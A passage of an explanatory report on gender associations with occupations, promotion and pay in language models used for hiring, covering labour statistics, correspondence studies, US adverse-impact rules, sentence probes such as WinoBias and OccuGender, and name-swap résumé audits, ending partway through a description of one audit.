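# Gender, occupation and salary associations in language models used for hiring and personnel decisions

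## What is measured, and where language models enter hiring and pay decisions

A language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to produce new text. Employers, job platforms and job-seekers use language models to match people with vacancies, write and screen résumés, and advise on pay. Much of the text the models learn from describes a labour market in which men and women tend to do different jobs for different pay. Researchers want to know whether the models reproduce that pattern, and whether it then affects decisions about individual people.

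Amazon abandoned an experimental résumé-screening tool in 2018 after internal audits revealed gender bias in its recommendations, according to *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025). The tool predated today's general-purpose chat models, so its failure is a reason to test them for similar bias but not evidence of how they behave.

### One application, from job suggestion to promotion

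Maria, an invented applicant, has five years' experience in accounts and wants a new job. A model may affect her search before she applies for anything, when a job platform picks the vacancies to show her, and she can't object to a vacancy she never sees. Many platforms have already built language models into their recommendations, according to Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, who also cite studies of older systems that give some cause for concern. Zhang and Kuhn found gender bias in the recommender systems of Chinese job boards, and Lambrecht and Tucker found that Facebook's advertisements for science and technology careers disproportionately reached men although the wording was neutral.

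She may next ask a chatbot to write her résumé, and her name alone could change what it writes. The employer's software then screens the résumé by comparing it with the job posting and returning a yes, a no or a score. Firms automate this step mainly because they often receive hundreds of résumés for one position. Ranking differs from screening because it compares applicants with each other. With 200 applicants and five interview slots, a difference in score too small to matter on a pass-or-fail screen can decide who gets an interview.

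If Maria receives an offer, she may ask a chatbot what salary to request, and the employer may ask one what to pay. A year later, her manager may use a model to draft her performance review, and the people who decide on promotions may receive a machine-written summary of several reviews. At these later stages the model mostly produces text or a suggested figure for a person to use, so its effect is harder to count than a rejection.

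Differences that look minor at any one stage of hiring can also add up across stages. If a woman's chance of passing each of four stages is 95 percent of an equally qualified man's, her chance of passing all four is about 81 percent of his (0.95⁴).

Evidence on how widely employers use such software is thin. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) state in passing, while describing a lawsuit against the vendor Workday, that virtually all Fortune 500 companies use Workday's AI-powered screening software. This is a loose measure of use because it doesn't show how many applications the software filters, whether a language model does the filtering, or what smaller employers do.

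### Associations, and three questions about a nurse

Here, an *association* is a statistical link that a model has learned between a gender and something else, such as an occupation, a promotion or a salary. Early studies looked for associations in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, by checking whether an occupation's title lay closer to words for men or for women. To find associations in a chat model, researchers usually write a *probe set*, a fixed collection of prompts or sentences, and compare the model's responses to them.

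Many tests vary a *gender cue*, which is any indication of a person's gender, such as a first name, a pronoun or an explicit statement. A first name can also suggest social class, so Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi avoided names and asked models about "Mr. X" and "Ms. X".

It is easy to run together three questions about what a model does with gender. Nursing shows the difference.

One measure is whether a model answers correctly when asked if most nurses are women. The correct answer is yes, which a workforce planner would want to get. Anyone can check the model's answer against official statistics.

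One thing researchers test is whether a model assumes that a particular nurse is a woman. In the sentence "The nurse phoned the surgeon because she was running late", the grammar does not settle who was late. In a 2023 study summarised by Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, Kotek and colleagues tested models on ambiguous pronouns like this one and found that the models disproportionately matched the pronoun to the stereotypical occupation. This is a guess about one person from the average of a group. It will usually be right for nurses, but wrong for every nurse who is a man.

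A name-swap audit tests whether a model treats a male applicant for a nursing job differently from a woman with the same record. The researcher holds the application constant and changes only the gender cue. The model usually does not have to guess the applicant's gender, because the name on the résumé indicates it. Its answers to questions about statistics and pronouns do not show how it will treat applicants. A model could state the exact share of nurses who are women, read every ambiguous nurse as "she", and still advance equally qualified men and women at the same rate. It could also rate the man as a poor fit, or favour him because male nurses are scarce.

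### The labour market behind the associations

We can judge the accuracy of a model's gender associations against employment and pay data. In the United States, women held 76.9 million of 163.5 million jobs in 2025, or 47 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), but they were spread very unevenly across occupations. The table gives the *female share*, the percentage of workers in an occupation who are women, for several broad groups. The shares and pay ratios are calculated from counts and median earnings of full-time employees in the last quarter of 2024, published in the BLS report *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026).

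| Occupation group | Female share | Women's median weekly pay as a share of men's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Construction and extraction | 3% | 72% |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 4% | 84% |
| Management, business and financial operations | 48% | 80% |
| Service | 53% | 84% |
| Professional and related | 55% | 72% |
| Office and administrative support | 70% | 85% |

Women's share of workers varies more between individual occupations than between broad occupational groups. Women are 20.5 percent of full-time software developers, according to the Institute for Women's Policy Research (IWPR, 2026), and more than 91 percent of secretaries and administrative assistants, according to a separate IWPR analysis.

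Among full-time employees, women's median weekly earnings in 2025 were $1,089 and men's were $1,326, a ratio of 82.1 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported in April that the ratio was 80.6 percent in the first quarter of 2026. These ratios are not adjusted for occupation, experience or hours beyond the full-time threshold. Part of the gap comes from men and women working in different occupations, but there are also gaps within occupations. IWPR puts women's earnings at 94.5 percent of men's among software developers and 70.6 percent among retail sales workers. These figures do not establish unequal pay for equal work either, because one occupational title covers many different jobs.

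Whether a model should reproduce such numbers depends on the question. If someone asks what women earn relative to men, 82.1 percent is a good answer. But if a woman asks what salary to request, and the model suggests 18 percent less than it would for a man with the same experience and offer, it is turning a description of the labour market into advice that would help preserve the pay gap. The right benchmark for a test of salary advice is therefore a gap of zero.

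### How researchers test human employers

The standard method for detecting hiring discrimination, the correspondence study, is older than language models. Researchers send fictitious applications to real vacancies, randomly assign names to applicants with comparable qualifications, and record which ones the employer contacts. Because the names are assigned at random, a reliable difference in contact rates must come from the employer's reaction to the name.

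Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan's 2004 paper "Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?" became a model for later studies. They sent résumés in response to help-wanted advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Gao and colleagues put the difference at about 3.2 percentage points on a base of 6.5 percent.

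Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) used the method on a much larger scale in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent more than 83,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, aiming for 125 vacancies per company, each in a different county. They planned to send each vacancy eight applications, in pairs with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. Half of all the names were distinctively female and half distinctively male. They also randomized ages, work histories and other details, then counted any contact from the employer within 30 days.

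About 24 percent of the applications drew a response, and Black names lowered the chance of a response by 2.1 percentage points. For gender, the *callback gap* is the share of men advanced to interview minus the share of women, in percentage points, so positive values favour men. Kline and colleagues found an average gap of almost exactly zero, with enough data to rule out an average of about 0.6 points or more in either direction.

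Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, and the two roughly cancelled out in that average. Companies' estimated gaps would differ by chance even if every employer behaved identically, so Kline and colleagues calculated the variance of the estimated gaps and subtracted the part that sampling error would produce. The remaining variation between companies had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, larger than the 1.9 points for race. The fifth of companies that discriminated most by gender accounted for nearly 60 percent of the contacts lost to gender discrimination. However, with false positives limited to 5 percent, the researchers could identify only one company that discriminated against men, a clothing retailer, and none that discriminated against women.

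The effect of gender also depended on race. A female name slightly raised the contact rate for white applicants and slightly lowered it for Black applicants, and the two effects differed by 1.4 points. An audit of people or models that reported only the overall callback gap would not show this.

The experiment predates ChatGPT. Contact gaps varied little with the outside software that ran the companies' hiring websites, and Kline and colleagues conclude that screening algorithms probably did not cause the differences between firms. Their results are a reasonable baseline for human employers, though only for the first step in hiring and for entry-level work at very large companies.

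Results differ in other jobs. In *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) analysed 36,880 applications they had sent in 2016 and 2017 on behalf of fictitious new college graduates. In management occupations, callback rates for White women, Black women, Black men and Hispanic men were 18 to 28 percent below the rate for otherwise identical White men. The researchers attribute the pattern to employers' discretion, arguing that beliefs about groups affect decisions less where an employer can check a test result or a certificate. Their best evidence is that two randomly assigned credentials narrowed the gap in jobs with little discretion but had no effect on it in jobs with a lot. However, that comparison pools everyone who was not a White man, so it is weaker evidence about gender alone. Braun and colleagues also cite audits from Australia and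 Sweden in which women did better in female-dominated occupations. Human bias therefore varies with the job and the employer, so there is no single human figure to compare a model with.

### Disparate treatment, adverse impact and the four-fifths guideline

US law distinguishes two kinds of employment discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as gender. *Adverse impact*, also called disparate impact, means a markedly lower selection rate for one group, whatever the employer intended. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, has sued employers over both. In one case, which Kline and colleagues describe, it alleged that a trucking company's physical abilities test had a disparate impact on women. In another, staff at a retail chain had told a male applicant that the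 company did not consider men for its sales jobs.

An employer cannot defend against a charge of disparate treatment by showing that an association is accurate. Rejecting a woman because women on average have less experience in some trade is still judging her by her sex. Kline and colleagues note that the Civil Rights Act typically forbids this kind of statistical discrimination as well as plain prejudice. A name-swap audit tests a model for the equivalent of disparate treatment. Adverse impact can occur even when a tool never sees a gender cue, and measuring it requires the selection rates of a real pool of applicants, whose qualifications may differ.

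The usual measure of adverse impact is the *impact ratio*, one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under a guideline in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The EEOC's technical guidance, *Title VII and AI* (2023), discusses how to assess adverse impact when a selection tool uses AI.

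Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, and a screening tool advances 30 of the women and 40 of the men. The selection rates are 0.30 and 0.40, so the impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, which is below the guideline, and the callback gap is +10 points. With so few applicants, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 14 percent of the time even if the tool favoured neither group, so the ratio is a reason to investigate but does not prove discrimination.

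The gap and the ratio can also lead to different conclusions. If the same tool advanced 80 women and 90 men, the gap would still be 10 points, but the ratio would be 0.89, well above the guideline. The racial gaps in the two correspondence studies show the same effect. Bertrand and Mullainathan's 3.2-point gap corresponds to a ratio of about 0.67, because callbacks were rare, while the 2.1-point gap that Kline and colleagues found corresponds to about 0.92. Readers need the underlying selection rates to judge whether a gap in percentage points is large.

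The EEOC may rescind the four-fifths guideline. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the EEOC that the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, are unconstitutional as the agency interprets and applies them. The Justice Department argued that the EEOC's guidelines pressured employers into racial discrimination. According to a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, former agency leaders replied that the Supreme Court has long held that employers can comply with both the disparate-treatment and disparate-impact provisions. The federal personnel office, OPM, has since removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. The EEOC has asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind them, as Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. According to the National Law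 Review, the regulatory agenda projected a final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Rescission would remove the four-fifths guideline from the EEOC's rules but would not repeal the statute. *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), an analysis by the employment law firm Constangy, advises employers to keep monitoring their selection rates because they would still be liable for disparate impact.

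## Sentence probes that link gender to occupation and promotion

Selection rates can be calculated only after a tool has judged applicants. Researchers can test for gender associations earlier and with less effort by giving a model single sentences about nurses, plumbers and engineers and recording which gender it links to each occupation. These tests predate chat models and take several forms, which often produce conflicting results. Their scores may not predict a model's decisions about applicants.

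### The word-embedding association test

Word embeddings give similar lists of numbers to words that people use in similar ways. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan turned this into a test of association. The researcher picks two sets of occupations, X (say, engineer and mechanic) and Y (nurse and secretary), and two sets of gender words, A (he, man) and B (she, woman). Each occupation w then gets a score:

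s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two words' lists, which is 1 when they point the same way. A positive s(w) means that the occupation lies closer to the male words. The effect size compares the two sets of occupations:

d = [mean of s(x) over X − mean of s(y) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w) over X and Y together

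Suppose s(w) is 0.14 for engineer, 0.10 for mechanic, −0.08 for secretary and −0.12 for nurse. The means of the two sets are 0.12 and −0.10, the standard deviation is about 0.11, and d is about 1.97, close to its maximum of 2. If all four scores were ten times smaller, d would still be 1.97. Because d measures how cleanly the two sets separate, it can be large even when the differences in similarity are very small.

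These embeddings also give a word the same list of numbers wherever it appears, whereas a chat model computes a new representation of the word in each sentence. This is one reason researchers now mostly test whole sentences.

### How researchers build a probe set

Studies that use sentence probes start with a list of occupations. *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs* (Chen, C R and colleagues, 2025) introduces OccuGender, a test built from US labour statistics. It includes twenty of the occupations with the highest shares of women, where women make up 89 percent of workers on average, and twenty of those with the highest shares of men, where women make up 6 percent. Using only extremes gives clear results but can't show how a model treats a mixed occupation such as bartending. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Döll, Döhring and Müller, 2024) instead uses 45 occupations across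 the whole range, from plumbers (2 percent women) to childcare workers (94 percent).

OccuGender's templates are sentences with a slot for the occupation. If a researcher writes a different sentence for each job, the model's response may reflect the wording rather than the job. In early trials, Chen, C R and colleagues found that models often linked active phrasing, such as "gave me suggestions", with men. OccuGender therefore puts every occupation into all 50 templates, which makes 2,000 prompts, and averages the results.

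The researcher also needs a list of gender terms to look for in the response, such as pronouns, words like "man" and "woman", or first names. A scoring rule then turns the model's response into a number. When the model's word probabilities are available, a common choice is the log ratio:

score = ln [P(male words | context) / P(female words | context)]

Suppose that after "The engineer was a", a model gives 4 percent of its probability to words such as "man", 1 percent to words such as "woman", and the other 95 percent to words unrelated to gender. Rescaling the two gender probabilities to add up to one gives 0.8 and 0.2, and the score is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. A score of zero would mean no lean, and −1.39 would mean an equally strong lean towards women. Rescaling leaves the ratio unchanged, but it hides how rarely the model would mention gender, which is 5 percent of the time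 in this example.

This score has another weakness. If the training text simply contains more male words than female ones, most occupations will look male. Bayes' rule separates the two influences:

ln [P(male | job) / P(female | job)] = ln [P(job | male) / P(job | female)] + ln [P(male) / P(female)]

The last term is the same for every job and reflects only how common male and female words are. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, avoided it by putting the pronoun first and comparing the probability of "doctor" after "He is a" with its probability after "She is a". In their example, the log probabilities were −9.72 and −9.77, which makes "doctor" about 5 percent more likely after "he". "Nurse" was about 2 percent more likely after "she". A model can therefore appear heavily skewed toward men on one kind of score and nearly neutral on the other.

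Finally, researchers compare the scores with labour statistics, often by plotting each occupation's share of female responses against its actual female share and fitting a straight line. A line through zero with a slope of 1 would mean the model reproduces the labour market, while a slope of 0 would mean the occupation makes no difference. The height of the line shows whether the model leans towards one gender overall, and it can change even if the slope stays the same.

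### Pronouns, blanks, completions and questions

The best-known probe set for pronoun resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to, is WinoBias, which Jieyu Zhao and colleagues released in 2018. It has 3,160 sentences (*The Confidence Trap*, 2026). Its creators classed each occupation as male or female according to which gender held most of its jobs in 2017 (*Bias after Prompting*, 2025).

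Chen, C R and colleagues give an example of this type of sentence: "the physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients". Only the physician has a reason to hire someone, so "he" must be the physician. If "she" replaces "he", the pronoun still refers to the physician, but the sentence now goes against the gender stereotype. Researchers compare a model's accuracy on pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. A model that relied only on meaning would do equally well on both.

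Winogender, also from 2018, works similarly but has only one occupation in each sentence. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) gives an example in which a surgeon operates on a child with great care, and then either "his tumor" or "his affection" has grown over time. The tumor must be the child's and the affection the surgeon's, whether the pronoun is "his" or "her". The set has 720 sentences, made from 120 templates that each appear with "he", "she" and "they", and with either a named participant, such as the child, or "someone".

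A masked-word probe hides the pronoun and has the model fill the blank. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) used this probe on WinoBias sentences and recorded the probabilities of the stereotypical word, the anti-stereotypical word and all other words. The third probability was useful because the gap between the first two alone can make a damaged model look fair. One method for removing bias from Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, shrank that gap almost to zero, but it also moved a lot of probability to unrelated words.

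Sentence completion probes stop just before the pronoun and let the model continue, which is close to what language models do in ordinary use. Question answering is the most direct form of probe. Half of OccuGender's templates are explicit. In one, the model is asked to picture a plumber and state the plumber's gender in one word. The other half are implicit. For example, the model is asked to talk about the last time it met a plumber, and the gender appears only in the pronoun it uses.

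### Promotion, dismissal and competence

Most probe sets cover only who does which job. Lu and colleagues tested two pronoun-resolution systems with 20 templates, including a few about what happens to people at work, such as "The [OCCUPATION] was promoted because he was hardworking" and a version in which the person "was fired because he was lazy". They replaced "he" with "she" and measured how much the system's score for linking the pronoun to the occupation changed.

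The systems linked "he" more strongly to bankers, engineers and scientists, and "she" more strongly to nurses, therapists and flight attendants. Lu and colleagues averaged the size of the difference over all occupations, ignoring its direction so that engineers and nurses would not cancel out. For one system the average was 3.00 on the system's own scale. When they retrained it on text that included a copy of each passage with the genders swapped, the average dropped by 66 percent and accuracy on the ordinary task did not fall. During normal training, the bias grew as the system got better at its task.

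These results don't show whether the systems associated promotion with men, because Lu and colleagues published averages over all the templates, most of which describe everyday states and moods, such as being hungry, tired or sad. A better test would compare a promotion sentence with a dismissal sentence for the same occupation. If the log ratio of "he" to "she" were 1.4 for an engineer who was promoted and 1.1 for an engineer who was fired, subtracting one from the other would cancel out the model's association of engineering with men. The difference of 0.3 would measure how much more strongly the model associated men with promotion than with dismissal.

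OpenAI used a design closer to this one when it tested GPT-3, its 2020 large language model. It prompted the model with "The [occupation] was a" for 388 occupations, then repeated the test with "competent" or "incompetent" before the occupation. The table gives the average scores, with the sign reversed so that positive values favour men.

| Opening | Average score | Equivalent odds, male to female |
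| --- | --- | --- |
| "The [occupation] was a" | 1.11 | 3.0 to 1 |
| "The competent [occupation] was a" | 2.14 | 8.5 to 1 |
| "The incompetent [occupation] was a" | 1.15 | 3.2 to 1 |

Adding "competent" to the sentence nearly tripled the odds of a male word, while adding "incompetent" hardly changed them. This looks like a link between competence and men in addition to the link between men and jobs, but the evidence comes from one pair of adjectives in one sentence frame, and OpenAI called its analysis preliminary. The test also doesn't measure how a model evaluates two people whose records it can read.

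### Results from GPT-3 to the models of 2026

When the sentence had no adjective, 83 percent of the 388 occupations leaned male. Legislators, bankers, emeritus professors, masons and sheriffs leaned heavily male, while midwives, nurses, receptionists and housekeepers leaned female. On Winogender, GPT-3 answered 64 percent of the questions correctly. Where the right answer was the occupation, it did better with female pronouns (82 percent) than with male ones (77 percent). Nearly all of the smaller versions did better with male pronouns on these questions. OpenAI took this difference as early evidence that stereotypes are less likely to mislead larger models.

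DeepMind's tests of its 2021 model, Gopher, only partly supported that. Larger models were more accurate on Winogender, but accuracy stayed considerably lower on sentences that went against a stereotype. The word-probability score did not change consistently with model size.

Training a model to follow instructions did not reliably weaken gender associations either. C. R. Chen and colleagues ran OccuGender on five open models from 2023 and 2024 and on the instruction-tuned version of each. When asked directly about female-dominated jobs, the base version of Llama 3 8B gave "female" 54 percent of the probability, and the instruction-tuned version gave it 85 percent. Female answers for these jobs rose in four of the five pairs on direct questions and in all five on implicit ones. Newer models did not always show weaker associations. For male-dominated jobs, the base version of Llama 2 answered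 "male" 74 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for Llama 3.

Models now write about women much more often than GPT-3's results would suggest. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) had ten models each write 75 story openings for each of 106 occupations, and inferred each character's gender from the name. Women made up at least 80 percent of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five. But the ranking of occupations by share of male characters still resembled the ranking in the US labour force. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.53 and 0.67 for nine of the ten models.

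Chen, Zhan and colleagues suspect that the surplus of women comes from post-training, the stages in which developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. They point out that GPT-2 XL, which had no post-training, wrote about men in 82 percent of its stories. But GPT-2 XL is also much older and smaller than the other models, so the comparison doesn't show that post-training is the cause.

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) used OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Each copy wrote short narratives about workers in 15 occupations without being told their gender, and a second model classified the gender of each character. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after fine-tuning on example answers, 2.77 times after training on preferences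 between answers, and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions.

Odds ratios help explain how a model can write about many more women and still keep its stereotypes. If a base model made half of its doctors women, multiplying the odds by 3.14 would raise the share to 76 percent. If it made 2 percent of its carpenters women, multiplying the odds by the same amount would raise the share to only 6 percent. In the OLMo results, the odds of a female character were more than a thousand times as high for a secretary as for a carpenter.

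The cause of the shift is unclear. Female words were only 7.7 percent more common than male ones in the fine-tuning data, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. Gadhia and colleagues had to prompt the base model differently because it could not follow instructions, so part of the increase from the base model to the first fine-tuned copy may come from the prompt. This difference in prompts does not affect the later increases, but the estimates are imprecise and their confidence intervals overlap.

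Stating the worker's gender made much less difference than the occupation. When Gadhia and colleagues' prompts stated whether the worker was a man or a woman, the base model portrayed women slightly more favourably, by 0.20 standard deviations on a measure of social regard. The difference between teachers and mechanics, the occupations with the highest and lowest regard, was 2.15 standard deviations.

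Other recent tests find the same stereotypes in different tasks. In *Bias after Prompting*, Llama 3 8B still showed stereotypical bias on WinoBias when the researchers had it reason step by step before answering, although the bias was smaller. *ProText* (2026) covers longer texts, which are closer to the references and performance reviews that employers might have a model rework. Models got the gender wrong less than 5 percent of the time when the original text used "he" or "she". When the text used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added a gendered one, calling nurses "she" and doctors "he". With a neutral term such as "healthcare worker", they chose male pronouns more often.

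Stereotypes also seem to matter more when a text is harder to read. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) added mistakes typical of second-language writers to test sentences. At an error rate of 30 percent, accuracy fell by 3.5 to 5.8 points on WinoBias sentences that fit a stereotype and by 8.7 to 11.3 points on those that went against one. The smaller loss is close to the loss on a general knowledge test, so the extra loss on sentences that went against a stereotype appears to come from the stereotype.

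Most of these results come from small open models, and comparable scores for the leading commercial models of 2026 are hard to find. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 performs similarly to its earlier models on prompts about bias, but that statement is about bias in general, not occupations specifically.

### How much the wording matters

Gopher's measured gender bias changed when DeepMind varied details of the test that should not have mattered. Replacing "was" with "is" in "The [occupation] was a" altered the result, as did the choice of gender terms. The bias was substantially lower when the researchers counted only "male" and "female" than when they added up a long list of gendered words.

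Döll and colleagues measured the effect of the prompt more systematically. They put their 45 occupations into 20 sentences and gave these to four models in three forms: with the pronoun masked, as two complete sentences to choose between, and cut off before the pronoun. They also asked for lists of first names that someone in each occupation might have. The table gives the share of female answers, calculated from their fitted lines, for an occupation in which exactly half the workers are women.

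| Model | Masked pronoun | Choice of two sentences | Completion | First names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 77% | 25% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 85% | 40% | 37% |
| PaLM 2 | 40% | 76% | 43% | 43% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 29% | 70% | 35% | 46% |

Changing the prompt shifted a model's answer by 36 to 57 points, while changing the model within one column shifted it by at most 20. GPT-4 seems biased towards men on the masked test and towards women on the two-sentence test. A single probe score therefore means little without the exact prompt, and models can be compared safely only if they all received the same prompt.

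Different probe sets can also rank the same models differently. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested five reward models, which score possible answers during a chat model's training. They used Winogender and StereoSet, a collection that pairs stereotypical statements with anti-stereotypical ones. The model that appeared least biased on Winogender had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet. Both tests may still be sound, because the study's version of Winogender checked whether a sentence scored higher with "he" or with "she", and a model with no overall preference for either can still prefer male engineers and female nurses.

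A model may also have seen public test items in training, which researchers call contamination. *WinoWhat* (2025) describes how contamination inflates scores on other tests. The usual check is to search the training data for long runs of words from the test, but this requires access to the data and can miss paraphrases. Döll and colleagues assumed that WinoBias and Winogender were in the training data of the models they tested, so they wrote new sentences. On WinoBias, contamination would probably make a model look less biased than it is, because a model that had memorised the answers would get the anti-stereotypical sentences right too. A narrow gap between scores on pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences is therefore less reliable evidence than a wide one.

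### When a score matches the labour statistics

On the masked test, GPT-4o's fitted line had a slope of 0.96, so its pronouns closely matched the gender makeup of US occupations. The slope cannot show whether this reflects accurate information about who does each job or stereotyping. "His" is right for about 98 plumbers in 100, but the sentence gives no information about the gender of the particular plumber.

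A slope near 1 shows that the balance of answers shifts with the occupation, but not that the model has learned the right percentages. Döll and colleagues set the models to give their most likely answer almost every time. A model that had learned that an occupation was 60 percent female, and used nothing else, would then answer "she" in all 20 sentences rather than in 12.

Occupations whose gender balance people misjudge can help separate the two readings, since knowledge should follow the statistics and stereotypes should follow people's beliefs. Kotek, Dockum and Sun, in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023), found that models' pronoun choices tracked people's beliefs about occupations more closely than the labour statistics. Chen, Zhan and colleagues found the same in all ten of their models. Their margins were modest, with a Kendall's tau between 0.03 and 0.12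 higher for beliefs than for statistics. The comparison also slightly favoured beliefs because, for instance, the survey of beliefs rated writers and authors separately, while the official data give both the same figure. Still, two studies with different methods found the same pattern, and it makes sense that models trained on people's writing would pick up their beliefs.

Even a perfect match with the labour statistics would not settle how a model should behave. Gadhia and colleagues use the statistics as a reference point and say that models need not match them. Chen, C R and colleagues deliberately do not define an ideal, because one user may want "he" and "she" equally often and another may want the model to assume no gender at all.

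WinoBias avoids much of this argument because its sentences have right answers. In a sentence where someone hires a secretary because "she" is overwhelmed, "she" is the person hiring. A model that chooses the secretary because most secretaries are women is wrong whichever side of the argument one takes, because it has let a fact about a group override the information in the sentence about a person.

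## Audits that score one applicant at a time

Unlike a sentence probe, a résumé contains evidence of how well someone does the job, and a model given five years of work history might not rely on a guess based on gender. Researchers test this by giving a model one application, asking for a score or a yes or no, and then repeating the request with a different name at the top. Most audits of this kind have found small gaps in favour of women, but the size of the gap, and sometimes its direction, depends on the model, the job and the design of the test.

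### How a name-swap audit works

The researcher first removes anything that hints at the applicant's gender, such as pronouns, titles or a degree from a women's college, then puts a man's name on one copy of the application and a woman's on another. Each copy goes to the model in a separate conversation, so the model never sees the two together and each request gives little sign of being a test. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five current models to describe in their own words what a request was for. When four identical applications appeared together under different names, the models described 89 percent of the requests as tests of fairness or bias. They described none of the requests containing a single application that way. When a multiple-choice question offered "a test of fairness" as an answer, the models gave that description much more often, but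 they also chose it for requests that compared no demographic groups.

An audit needs names that signal gender clearly and little else. For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) sampled names from North Carolina's voter file, trained a classifier to predict race and gender from them, and kept the twenty names that most strongly signalled each combination. They then asked the models to state each applicant's gender, and the answers usually matched the intended gender more than 90 percent of the time. Without this check, an audit might find no gap only because the model had not inferred gender from the names. In *Bias in the Tails* (2026), the male and female names within each racial group share a surname, so only the first name differs.

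*AgentFairBench* (2026) treats names as only a coarse proxy for how others perceive a person, because names also suggest social class. Some researchers state the gender outright instead, although this looks less like an ordinary résumé. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) used common male and female names in one experiment, and gender-neutral names followed by "(he/him)" or "(she/her)" in another. The models rated women as more qualified than men in both, and the difference was clearer with pronouns.

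Matching the applications matters as much as choosing the names. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side experiments, the rule for assigning names accidentally gave Black applicants weaker applications, and their average score was 0.42 points lower than White applicants' on a five-point scale. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers compared scores for the same applications. Matched pairs prevent this mistake because each application serves as its own control.

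Scores also vary by chance, because a model normally picks its words partly at random. The same résumé may score 7 on one run and 8 on the next. Most of these audits run each prompt only once, with the model's "temperature" set to zero so that it always picks the most likely word. Vohra and Ravikiran point out that some commercial services give varying answers even at that setting. Gerszberg and colleagues left the randomness on and averaged over 25 names per gender for each of 120 résumés. A useful control is to replace one man's name with another man's, which shows how often a decision changes for reasons unrelated to gender.

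### Average scores and spread

Two groups can have the same average score and still fare differently. *JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) calls a difference in average outcomes *Level bias* and a difference in how widely outcomes vary *Spread bias*. Suppose a model scores five résumés at 7 each under men's names, and at 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 under women's names. Both averages are 7, so there is no Level bias. An employer who interviews everyone scoring at least 8 would see two women and no men, while one who rejects everyone below 7 would turn away two women and no men. Whether Spread bias helps or hurts a group therefore depends on the employer's cutoff.

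Wang and colleagues looked for both kinds in ten models, using 300 real résumés from healthcare, finance and construction. They made three versions of each résumé, one labelled "Gender: Male", one labelled "Gender: Female" and one with no gender label, and had each model score every version from 0 to 10. They ranked the three scores for each résumé, with ties sharing a rank, and compared the average ranks of the male and female versions. They used a permutation test to check whether chance could explain a difference. The test shuffles the gender labels many times and counts how often the shuffled data produce a gap as large as the real one.

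All ten models ranked the female versions higher on average. The difference was statistically significant in at least one industry for seven of them, and in all three industries for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. In five models, the disadvantage for men was significantly larger in healthcare, where women hold about 65 percent of jobs worldwide, than in the other industries. Wang and colleagues found no Spread bias in any model.

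Wang and colleagues also tested whether longer résumés reduce the gender gap, as they should if a model uses gender to fill in missing information about an applicant. They cut the résumés to roughly 10, 40 and 60 percent of their content, and for eight of the ten models the gap did not change reliably with length. They concluded that these models had a fixed gender preference. But their significance threshold was very strict, at 0.05 percent, so they could have missed a modest effect of length. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the disadvantage for men grew as the résumés got shorter.

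Four models, including GPT-4o, gave men an impact ratio below four-fifths in at least two industries. These ratios overstate the effect on real hiring because the calculation assumes that the male and female versions of one résumé compete for the same job, where the slightest preference decides who gets it. In a real pool, most applicants differ in other ways, so a small preference changes fewer outcomes.

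### Thirteen models, 48,048 pairs each

Gao and colleagues tested the most models. They took 6,006 entry-level vacancies at large US companies and invented four applicants for each. Every applicant appeared under four names, which suggested a Black man, a Black woman, a White man and a White woman. Comparing men with women of the same race gives 6,006 × 4 × 2 = 48,048 pairs. The researchers gave each model the vacancy's company, job title, location and date, along with the applicant's profile, and had it answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone screen.

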